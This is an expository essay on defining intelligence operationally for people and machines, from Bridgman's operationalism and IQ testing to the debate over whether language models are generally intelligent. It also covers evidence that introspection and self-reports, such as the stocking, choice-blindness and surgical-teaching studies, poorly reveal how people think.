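# Defining intelligence operationally, and why our sense of our own abilities is a poor basis for it

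## What is an operational definition, and why seek one for intelligence?

An operational definition gives the meaning of a word as a procedure, usually a measurement or a scored test, for deciding whether or how far the word applies. Anyone who repeats the procedure should get the same answer. Physicists define length this way, and psychologists have tried to do the same for intelligence since the early twentieth century. Intelligence is harder to define this way, partly because most people already have a sense of what it is from introspection, which is observing one's own mental processes to learn about them, and from self-estimates, which are judgements of one's own ability. An operational definition cannot rely on either, because no second person can carry them out. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have another reason to want such a definition, because they disagree about whether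 machines already in use are intelligent, and further facts about the machines do not seem to settle the disagreement.

A disagreement of this kind appeared in the journal *Nature*, where Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are generally intelligent. A language model is an AI system that first learns to predict text and is then usually trained further to answer questions and act. As Johnson reports for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into tiers. The lowest, named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by their conversation, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. An expert tier covers gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and a superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that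 the best models had reached the first two. In extracts published by the philosophy news site Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they reason that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and they would treat machines the same way. Their definition is behavioural, meaning that it depends only on what a system does and not on how it does it.

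Alfredo Vannacci (2026) replied in the same journal with *AI and the human mind*. He does not dispute the models' performances, but he argues that engineers built the models and know how they work, by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this is enough to explain the behaviour without supposing any intelligence. No such alternative explanation is available for human behaviour. He would accept that a machine had artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, only on evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain what it did.

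A thousand more transcripts would give neither side a reason to change its position. An operational definition would help in a limited way. If the two sides had agreed beforehand on the tasks, the time limit, the permitted tools and the pass mark, either could check whether a given model had passed. If they could not agree on any procedure, that would suggest they use one word for both how well a system performs and how it produces that performance. Vannacci's condition is not yet a procedure. A program's mechanism produces all of its output, so it is hard to say what observation could meet the condition. Chen and colleagues come only somewhat closer. They offer levels of evidence without a scoring rule, and they say outright that no "bright line" test exists.

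### Bridgman and the measurement of length

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter under extreme pressure, gave the demand for procedures its best-known form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what a pressure measurement could mean. He also took a lesson from Einstein. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, without saying how anyone would find out. Einstein specified a way to do so with light signals, and the answer turned out to depend on how the observer moves. Bridgman (1927) generalised from this in *The logic of modern physics*: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

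Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, a person lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts the repetitions. To measure a large tract of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from its two ends, reads off the angles and calculates the remaining distances. The calculation assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the geometry of the beams is Euclidean. Measuring with the rod requires neither assumption. Bridgman held that, strictly, the surveyor has measured something else, which ought to have another name. Physicists use one name because the two procedures give the same number, within experimental error, wherever both are possible. At the distance of the stars the rod is useless, so physicists cannot compare the two procedures. For Bridgman, a star's distance of 100,000 light years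 was conceptually different in kind from the 100 metres to a goal post.

This is the known cost of the approach: two procedures define two concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that science would end up with an endless supply of lengths and temperatures. For intelligence the bill is higher still, since every test, and every new edition of a test, would define an intelligence of its own. Bridgman's practical remedy, to check that two procedures agree where their ranges overlap, is open to psychologists as well. (Most philosophers later gave up the claim that a procedure exhausts a concept's meaning, and many psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools.)

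Bridgman added a warning that matters for machines, which is that a concept has meaning only in the range where somebody has carried out the operations. He even asked whether a metre stick still gives the right length for a moving street car once the measurer has jumped aboard with it. He believed it did, but only an experiment could show it.

### What the tests test

Psychologists had a definition of this type four years before Bridgman's book, and it came out of a public quarrel. The United States Army had tested recruits on a large scale during the First World War, and in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) attacked the idea that such a test measures intelligence as a foot rule measures length. People have learned to isolate length, he wrote, but not intelligence. By his account, testers put a puzzle in the test for twelve-year-olds if about 60 per cent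 of twelve-year-olds and about 20 per cent of eleven-year-olds could solve it. In his view, nobody knew whether the puzzles tested intelligence, an aspect of it, or something else.

Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) started from a similar admission but reached a different conclusion. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote. He called this a narrow definition and defended it only as a starting point until observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He would have preferred a technical term, because the everyday word covers much more than a test does. The army had competent surgeons who scored low, and he saw no paradox in this because the test measured something other than their knowledge and skill.

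The observation that Boring had in mind was correlation, a number that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. An intelligence test is a battery of different tasks, for instance arithmetic, relations between words, and logical puzzles. When many people take the whole battery, those who do well at one task tend to do well at the others, though far from perfectly. Psychologists explain this by supposing that each task involves one ability common to all of them, the general factor, and one that is special to the task. In symbols, a person's score on task *i* is

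*x*ᵢ = *a*·*g* + *s*ᵢ

where *g* is the person's level on the general factor, *a* is the weight of that factor in the task, and *s*ᵢ is the special part. If the special parts are unrelated to each other, they partly cancel when the tester adds up the scores, while the contributions of *g* accumulate. Take as an illustration ten tasks with equal weights, any two of which correlate at 0.4. A single task then correlates with *g* at 0.63, and the total of all ten at 0.93. This is why testers use batteries, and why Boring said that there is no test of pure intelligence. The general factor is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that nobody observes directly and that they infer from several measurements.

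The resulting score shows where a person stands among other people. In Boring's day the intelligence quotient was the ratio of a child's tested age level to their actual age. Modern tests compare a person with a reference sample of the same age group, whose average is set at 100. Such scores depend on who is in the sample. Before the war psychologists put the average adult's "mental age" at about sixteen. After the army results they lowered it to about fourteen, because they had better data on what an average adult could do.

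None of this transfers automatically to a machine. The general factor describes how people differ from one another, and the correlations behind it come from human test-takers. A child who is unusually quick at arithmetic will probably do better than average at word puzzles, but a pocket calculator's superior arithmetic is no evidence that it can do anything else. Boring made the same point about animals when he argued that opening a puzzle-box could not count as a test of intelligence until somebody had shown that it correlates with one. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) therefore describe AGI in terms of the variance that artificial systems share across their performances. To measure this, researchers would have to test many systems on many tasks and compute new correlations.

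The conditions of an intelligence test also change when the examinee is a machine. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence operationally, for people and machines, as the maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with objective scoring. For a person, "novel" means that the examinee has not seen the questions or, ideally, even the type of question. A language model's training text may have included the questions, or thousands like them, in which case a high score is closer to what they call achievement or expertise. "Standardized" means that every examinee gets the same instructions and procedure. For a model, this must also cover the harness, the software around the model that controls its input, memory and available actions during the test. Time limits are also a problem, because testers set them to spread out people's scores and a computer may finish in a second. As with Bridgman's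 use of a metre stick on a moving street car, applying the same procedure to a machine may not give a result with the same meaning, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### How far existing definitions diverge

Existing verbal definitions of intelligence seem to give little help in choosing a procedure. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Only a handful mention tests. Many use words such as "understand", "reason" and "comprehend", and The Open University's course text *Machines, minds and computers* fairly objects that these are as vague as "intelligence" itself.

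Some of the 71 definitions differ only in phrasing, but others would classify the same cases differently. The psychologists Lewis Terman and Anne Anastasi defined intelligence, respectively, as the ability to think abstractly and as the combination of abilities required for survival and advancement within a particular culture. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense space of possibilities, and Roger Schank defined it as "getting better over time". A strong chess program that never learns from its games easily meets Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition but fails Schank's. Whether it thinks abstractly is debatable, and Anastasi's definition hardly applies because the program has no culture in which to advance.

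Legg and Hutter gave such differences less weight. They thought many of the definitions said the same thing in different words, and they combined the recurring features into their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on and gets observations, and sometimes rewards, from. The definition doesn't mention learning or understanding because, in their view, an agent needs both to succeed in a wide range of environments. It is concise, but it isn't neutral among the earlier definitions, since Terman's abstract thought now counts only so far as it helps an agent succeed. Gignac and Szodorai object that it leaves out the requirement that the goals be new to the system.

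It also centres on goals, which Terman's definition does not mention. A goal here is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that a system's actions tend to bring about and that helps explain those actions. The system need not feel any desire. The better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal, the more goal-directed the system is. Researchers disagree about whether an intelligent system must have goals, and whether an observer must be able to see them.

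### Four uses of a definition

People disagree partly because they want the definition for different purposes. The least demanding purpose is to pick out clear cases. In the extracts in Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues do this when they call humans paradigm examples of general intelligence and say a pocket calculator lacks it. A vague definition is good enough for that purpose, as long as the hard cases don't need to be settled yet.

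Ranking systems by intelligence also requires a scale on which any two systems have a place, and some reason to think that a higher number means more of the same thing. Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky's optimization power depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by a given ranking, as the one a system achieved. The smaller that share, the greater the system's optimization power. François Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency compares the new skill a system gains with the experience and prior knowledge it uses. These scales can rank the same systems differently. For example, a machine with a vast store of built-in knowledge might achieve a great deal while learning very inefficiently.

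An engineer who wants a definition to guide construction needs a quantity that is easy to compute often and that still measures the same thing when a whole team is working to raise it. Human test scores do badly on the second requirement, because people can raise their scores by practicing the questions, and the scores then may not show how well they handle unfamiliar ones. For much the same reason, Gignac and Szodorai expect current training and testing practices to produce artificial expertise.

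A definition can also trigger a legal or contractual duty. Suppose a contract ends one firm's rights in another firm's technology when AGI arrives. The two firms need a named test, a fixed harness, a pass mark, and an examiner who gains nothing from the result. The pass mark may be arbitrary, as a voting age is, as long as both sides can tell when a system has reached it. The tiers that Chen and colleagues propose would leave much open to dispute. By Johnson's account, the expert tier includes "competent creative and practical reasoning", and the firms would still have to agree on who marks it and how.

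## Why not define intelligence by observing our own thinking?

Engineers who want to build an intelligent machine can get ideas by noticing what seems to happen when they think, though no examiner could use this source in a test. In 1969 John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, and Patrick Hayes drew on such observations to define intelligence. They acknowledged the risks of doing so in their paper, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*.

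McCarthy and Hayes began with the behavioural alternative, on which a machine is intelligent if it solves certain classes of problems that require intelligence in humans, or survives in an intellectually demanding environment. They called this vague, presumably because nobody can list the problems that require intelligence in humans without already having some view of what intelligence is. They thought someone might make it more precise in purely behavioural terms, but they did not try.

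So McCarthy and Hayes turned to structures that are apparent to introspection, mainly knowledge of facts. When people plan a trip to the airport, it seems to them that they know certain things (the car is in the garage, the flight leaves at noon) and draw conclusions from them. McCarthy and Hayes wanted machines that work this way. They saw two risks. People may only think that they use facts, and some things may meet the behavioural standards of intelligence without being organised this way inside. They accepted both risks because they thought fact-manipulating machines were the best bet for building artificial intelligence and for understanding natural intelligence.

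Their definition has four conditions. An intelligent entity has an adequate model of the world, including mathematics and its own goals and mental processes. It is clever enough to answer from that model a wide variety of questions that it asks itself, such as what will happen next, what will happen if it takes a certain action, what another person wants, and whether it can work something out alone or has to ask. It can get more information from outside when it needs to, and it can carry out the tasks that its goals demand and its physical abilities permit.

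McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence, defined this way, into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part is a representation of the world in which the solution to a problem follows from the facts expressed. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. In chess, the rules and the position determine the best moves, and a short program can represent both, so nearly all the difficulty is heuristic. Planning a trip to the airport takes little search but a lot of knowledge about cars, roads and luggage. McCarthy and Hayes thought that most AI research until then had focused on the heuristic part, and their paper is about the epistemological part.

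McCarthy and Hayes's definition is not yet operational. A tester can watch whether a machine looks things up and completes tasks, but whether its model of the world is "adequate" depends on which questions the tester asks, and they admitted that they had no representative set. In 1969 a tester could at least read the facts in the program, because a programmer had written them as sentences of logic. A present-day language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and researchers dispute whether these amount to a model of the world. If such a system is intelligent, it may well be one of the differently organised systems that McCarthy and Hayes allowed for.

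### MacKay's features of intellect

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied information and the brain, had taken a different approach at a 1958 symposium in Teddington, near London, where McCarthy also spoke. In *Operational Aspects of Intellect*, he complained about the word "intelligence" and looked for features of intellect that can be described operationally. These included the weight a thinker gives to evidence, the threshold for deciding, the sense of nearing a solution, and the range of alternatives considered.

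A doctor diagnosing a feverish patient can observe her own reasoning, but a tester can also measure aspects of it from the outside. The tester can present the findings one at a time and record how far each one shifts the doctor's opinion, when she stops asking for more, and how many diseases she still considers possible. The tester can even measure her sense of nearing a solution by asking for a rating every ten seconds and checking whether the ratings rise before a correct answer. The same methods would work on a machine, but they would give a profile rather than an amount of intelligence. A low threshold for deciding leads to hasty mistakes and a very high one prevents any decision, so the tester still needs an independent standard of success to judge which profile is better.

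MacKay also doubted that people could discover their own system of classification, which matters for the bet that McCarthy and Hayes made. Someone who reports that the car is in the garage has already sorted the scene into cars and garages. The report contains the result of that sorting but not how it was done, and anyone who tries to describe the sorting has to use the categories it produced. A builder who copies only the reported facts therefore leaves out whatever process recognized a pattern of light as a car.

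### Results without processes

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had similar doubts about nearly all thinking. In his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) wrote that when people are asked how they solved a hard problem, they can usually say only that the answer occurred to them, or that they suddenly realised it. These phrases describe when the answer arrived but not what produced it.

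Minsky suggests watching yourself closely as you turn a corner on foot. Before the turn you tip your body so that you begin to fall towards the inside, and the next step catches you and sends you off in the new direction. Most people have done this many thousands of times, aware only of their intention to go that way. Minsky's explanation is that the conscious parts of the mind specialise in using the other parts, which doesn't require knowing how they work, just as a driver doesn't need to understand the engine.

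Minsky argues that closer attention would not help much. Even people who could perceive the signals in their own spinal cord would probably make no sense of them, because they would lack the concepts. Scientists who study locomotion have recorded such signals for decades, and what they understand of them comes from mechanics and control engineering. Minsky concludes that nobody seems ever to have found out much about the mind's underlying programs by self-analysis. That is a sweeping claim to rest on everyday examples, and psychologists have since tested what people can report about their own judgements. But the corner is a fair example of something a person can do expertly every day without knowing the method.

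The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, and his first examples were cycling and swimming. A cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi thought the cyclist must in some sense know the separate muscular acts, since they coordinate them, but knows them only by relying on them while attending to the ride as a whole.

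If he is right, introspection not only gives us a poor view of our thinking but also interferes with it, because attending to the parts of a performance disrupts the whole. A batter who looks at the bat misses the ball. If you say the word "table" twenty times and listen carefully to the sound, the meaning fades. So someone who tries to observe their own understanding may stop it from working normally.

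Polanyi extended the point from bodily skills to recognition, which is closer to what people usually mean by intelligence. We know a familiar face at a glance, yet any description we can give of it would fit millions of other people. The British police of his day had witnesses build a composite picture from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, and even then the picture was only one clue among several. He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The participants came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but picked the wrong ones when asked which syllables preceded it.

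This knowledge need not stay hidden. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that this can help in training, but he claims that the skilled person did not need to be able to state them. This is a reason not to rely on the performer's own account, but an outside observer can still measure the performance.

One of his arguments does apply to operational definitions too. Defining any term for things in the world eventually requires someone to point at examples, and the learner must use their own intelligence to grasp what the examples have in common. Bridgman's surveyor must likewise know how to sight a distant point, which can't be learned entirely from a manual. Written instructions alone therefore cannot guarantee that two examiners will give a test in the same way. But two examiners can score the same answers, compare their marks, and look for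 the reason if they differ. Introspection can't be checked this way because no second person can repeat it.

### Effort is a poor guide to difficulty

The effort we notice in our own thinking is a misleading measure of how much intelligence a task takes. Long division feels like work and seeing a teacup does not, so people naturally assumed that division takes more intelligence. Those who first connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms found that seeing was harder to program.

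In the late 1960s Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert built a robot that stacked children's blocks. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky explains that a builder must not take its next block from the ones already supporting the tower. People hardly have to think about this, but someone had to work out a policy for the robot. Minsky came to believe that many everyday problems are much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults find hard, and that in general "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

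Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the same thing in other laboratories. The first AI programs played games, proved theorems and solved calculus problems nearly as well as people, though only in narrow domains. The hand-eye robots of about 1965 had more powerful computers and larger programs, but they could only sometimes, with luck, find and grab a bright block on a dark table, as Moravec (1984) recalls in *Robots That Rove*. A camera image reaches the computer as an array of up to a million numbers, each giving the shade of one point, and nothing in the array marks where the block ends and the table begins. The Stanford Cart, a mobile robot that ran until 1980, computed for about 15 minutes before each one-metre move and took about five hours to cross a large room.

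The contrast remained when Moravec (1991) published *The Universal Robot*. His university had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine to find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable. The observation that reasoning is easy for computers and perception is hard is now known as Moravec's paradox.

Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are bad at it. Moravec's example is William Shanks, who spent several years calculating pi to 707 decimal places, finished in 1873, and got every digit after the 527th wrong. We overlooked our skill at seeing because all people and most animals share it. If this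 explanation is right, the effort we put into a task reflects how poorly our brains are suited to it and is weak evidence about the task itself.

A participant in an online discussion of alien intelligence illustrated this with a thought experiment about a species with very quick minds and a weaker sense of space than ours. Its members can throw and catch accurately, but only by thinking about it as they do it. They would consider baseball much stronger evidence of intelligence than we do. A species with an inborn gift for mathematics might rate our geometry about as highly as we rate a crow's ability to count. If each species defined intelligence by what requires conscious effort from its own members, they would disagree about the same ballplayer. Neither species could find its mistake by introspecting more carefully, since both would be reporting their effort correctly.

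Some people have concluded that we should simply reverse the intuition and expect whatever is hard for us to be easy for machines. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes this in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox by taking a sample of all tasks and plotting their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy only for people or easy only for machines. They pay little attention to noughts and crosses, which is easy for both, or to predicting share prices, which is hard for both. Anyone who leaves out such cases will see a strong inverse relation whether or not one exists.

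Narayanan adds that the early reasoning programs did well only in closed domains with completely specified rules, and that computer vision, once a standard example of what machines find hard, improved dramatically around 2012. He also doubts the evolutionary explanation, since reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill. These are good objections to treating the paradox as a law or a forecast, but they do not make effort a useful measure. The blocks and the Cart show that a task can feel effortless and still need an enormous amount of machinery, and Narayanan's own examples suggest that whether a task feels easy or hard to us predicts little about how hard it is for a machine.

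### Introspection as a source of ideas

McCarthy knew most of this and still recommended introspection. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) argued that human self-awareness, as people observe it in themselves, is the best clue available for now for studying self-awareness in machines. He thought it might be more useful than the literature of experimental psychology, because it supplies more ideas, and researchers can check whether an idea is useful by considering programs that implement it. However, he wrote that people can observe their intentions but not the state of their brains at a more basic level, and he regarded many aspects of human self-awareness as bugs.

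One of McCarthy's examples shows how the method is supposed to work. Suppose you have to colour a map of the United States with four colours so that no two neighbouring states match. While planning, you may notice that California can wait, because it has only three neighbours and a fourth colour will be left for it however you colour the rest. With California set aside, Arizona has only three remaining neighbours, so it can wait as well. According to McCarthy, every state can be postponed in this way, and if you then colour them in reverse order you never have to undo a choice. The idea came from watching oneself plan, but a person who had never introspected could verify it by counting neighbours.

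Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made the most systematic use of what people report while they think. They and Cliff Shaw had already written the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that, according to Moravec in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles*, found proofs like a novice human logician by means of massive searches. To find out how people manage with much less search, Newell and Simon gave students strings of logical symbols and a list of permitted transformations, and asked them to turn one string into another while saying aloud what they were doing. Newell and Simon then compared the transcripts with the step-by-step record of a program, the General Problem Solver. The program compares the current string with the target string, picks out a difference, such as a wrong sign, and looks for a transformation that reduces that type of difference. If the transformation does not fit the current string, the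 program sets a new goal of changing the string so that it fits.

*GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961) compares one student's words with the program's record and finds long stretches of agreement. It also reports where the two differed. At one point the student decided that he should have applied an earlier rule to only one side of the expression and went back to correct it, but nothing in the program corresponded to that correction.

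The disagreement is as valuable as the agreement, because it shows that the comparison could have counted against Newell and Simon's theory. They asked the student what he was working on, rather than for a theory of his own mind, and treated his words as data that a theory had to fit. Even a perfect fit would have left open whether his brain used the program's method or another that produces the same remarks. But the program did solve problems, so its method was at least sufficient for that.

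Using introspection as a source of hypotheses is different from making it the standard in a definition. An unreliable source of hypotheses can still be useful, because a bad hypothesis produces a program that fails, and the programmer finds out. But if we define intelligence as having the structures we find in ourselves, any mistake about those structures becomes part of the definition, and we then reject capable machines for lacking something that we may not have either. McCarthy and Hayes did some of both. Their remark about the "best bet" presents knowledge of facts as a hypothesis about how to build intelligence, but their first condition makes a model of the world part of the definition.

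### Experts who could not state their rules

Expert systems gave the hypothesis a large practical test. These programs of the 1970s and 1980s were meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement from stated rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to diagnose bacterial infections, had several hundred rules. One rule applied to blood infections. If the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism had probably entered through the gut, the program took this as evidence of strength 0.7, on a scale up to 1, that the organism was *Bacteroides*. The number is an example of MacKay's weight of evidence, and the researchers got it by asking doctors.

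Engineers seldom got a specialist's rules in a single interview. An engineer would question the specialist, write down rules, run them on real cases and bring back the wrong answers. The specialist would see at once that an answer was wrong and remember an exception nobody had mentioned, and the engineer would add another rule. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of this work at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. Polanyi had described the reason in 1962, when he wrote that medical students cannot learn diagnosis from a textbook's list of symptoms and have to practise at the bedside under a teacher.

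The systems did match experienced people in some narrow fields. Most of what they lacked was knowledge that no specialist would think to mention. Moravec remarked that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Doctors may have no rule against treating bicycles, and if they do, they would not discover it by introspection in an interview.

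*Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. A plant pathologist stated one set, and a program derived the other from several hundred diseased plants with known diagnoses. On new cases, the pathologist's rules ranked the correct disease first about 72 per cent of the time, and the derived rules about 98 per cent. His rules therefore described his skill less accurately than the derived rules did, though he may have lost something in translating his judgement into the program's format. A single comparison in one narrow field cannot settle how well experts in general know their own methods.

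## How much do people know about how they think?

The pathologist whose rules for soybean diseases did worse than a program's was trying to state a whole skill in a format that was new to him. People might do better at explaining a single choice they have just made. Psychologists have tested this by setting up situations where they know some of what influences people's choices or answers, then comparing people's explanations with those known influences.

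In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. They asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then asked why. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

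They also retell an older experiment that is closer to what people mean by intelligence. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. Once people had found the easier solutions and were stuck on the last, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me."

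After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have remembered its effect. Maier gave some participants a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause such a response and report that, rather than observing their own thinking. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the share of target answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. On this view, people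 are right about their reasons when the real cause is plausible, but an outsider with the same general knowledge would be right just as often.

Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Yet their participants insisted that the other witnesses had made no difference, and so did people who had only heard the experiments described.

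### Two objections to the stocking experiment

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments show that such mistakes happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary life. They add that they were bad at predicting what would influence people. Most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be harmless did have one.

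The stocking result also describes the shoppers as a group. Even if position had no effect, about a quarter of them would have picked the rightmost of the four pairs, so some of those who denied its influence may have been correct, but nobody can tell which ones.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking case, objects instead that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might feel each pair in turn and find the last one smoothest. She can truthfully report that she decided this way. She does not know that a different pair would have seemed smoothest in the same spot, and she would have to run the experiment to find out. This is a fair defence of her honesty and even her accuracy, but she still cannot say why the last pair seemed smoothest, which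 anyone trying to explain her judgement would want to know.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) at Lund University in Sweden called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research. Yet they knew of no experimental programme that continued it. They had already introduced a method for catching individuals in the mistake.

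In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen picture across the table and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other picture instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 rounds, or 13 per cent. When their later remarks were also counted, they noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked less alike.

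Some participants who missed the swap explained their choice by naming a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, such as her smile. Many reasons were too general to match to one face. Independent raters who did not know which rounds were genuine found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices. Johansson told The Digest, in a report on the website of The Psychologist, that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were afraid to say so.

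If participants explained choices they never made with as much detail and confidence as their real choices, a listener can't use detail or confidence to judge whether an explanation is sincere or accurate. But the experiment does not show how anyone chose a face. A participant may have known what attracted her, forgotten it within seconds, and then described the picture in her hand.

### Reporting what is in attention

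Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought the sceptics had asked people the wrong questions. Simon had worked with Newell on programs that imitated the steps students described aloud while solving problems, and he wanted to know when such speech is good evidence. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), he and Ericsson argued that people can report the information they are attending to while they work on a task. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two" as they go. Speaking may slow them down, particularly if they were thinking in pictures and have to put the pictures into words, but it need not change the steps.

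The answer to a "why" question may never have been in the speaker's attention, in which case the speaker can only infer it from general beliefs about what causes what. Delay also makes reports less reliable, because people forget what they were attending to. They can often still recall it just after a short task, but much less so after a long one or when asked how they generally solve such problems.

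Given these conditions, the shoppers' mistake is unsurprising, since few of them would have been thinking about position. Maier's participants could not have reported how they got the idea of a pendulum, even though he asked immediately, because it came to them in one step, with nothing in between to notice. Ericsson and Simon therefore agree with Nisbett and Wilson about a good deal, but they add that many tasks involve a long series of intermediate results, and that a person who says them aloud gives researchers enough detail to refute a theory of how the task was done.

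Practice shortens the series of steps a person attends to. A learner driver attends to the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever, while an experienced driver just changes gear. So Ericsson and Simon's account predicts that the people who are best at a task will have the least to say about its steps.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, 2008) filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a junior doctor to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible scope. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and asked them afterwards to add anything they had left out. An investigator then went through the films, questioned the surgeons closely, and drew up a checklist of steps and decisions, such as deciding how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm.

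All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. While teaching, they mentioned 43, 25 and 38 per cent of the decisions. They said what to do (61, 46 and 50 per cent of the steps) more often than they explained how to do it (50, 30 and 26 per cent).

A later study at the same university examined how experts teach a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut into the front of the neck to open the airway. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that three experts left out an average of 73 per cent of the decisions when teaching it. In a later interview they described 44 per cent of all the steps without help, and only 66 per cent even with prompting. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, say that experts in general omit about 70 per cent of their decisions,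 but that figure comes from their description of a training course. The two surgical studies are too small to support a general figure, and the cricothyrotomy list had only five decisions.

Sullivan and colleagues believe that experts can no longer access what they leave out. Their procedure suggests something milder, because the same three surgeons supplied the missing decisions in interviews, when the investigator, who had reviewed the films, asked specific questions. However, a surgeon asked how he decides how hard to push may offer a sensible theory, as Nisbett and Wilson's participants did. Neither study checked the surgeons' answers against what actually guided their hands.

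### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overrate how well they understand things they use every day. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported this in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated their understanding of how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.

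Most people know that a zipper's slider joins the two rows of teeth when it moves up and separates them when it moves down. Fewer can describe the shape inside the slider that lets it do both.

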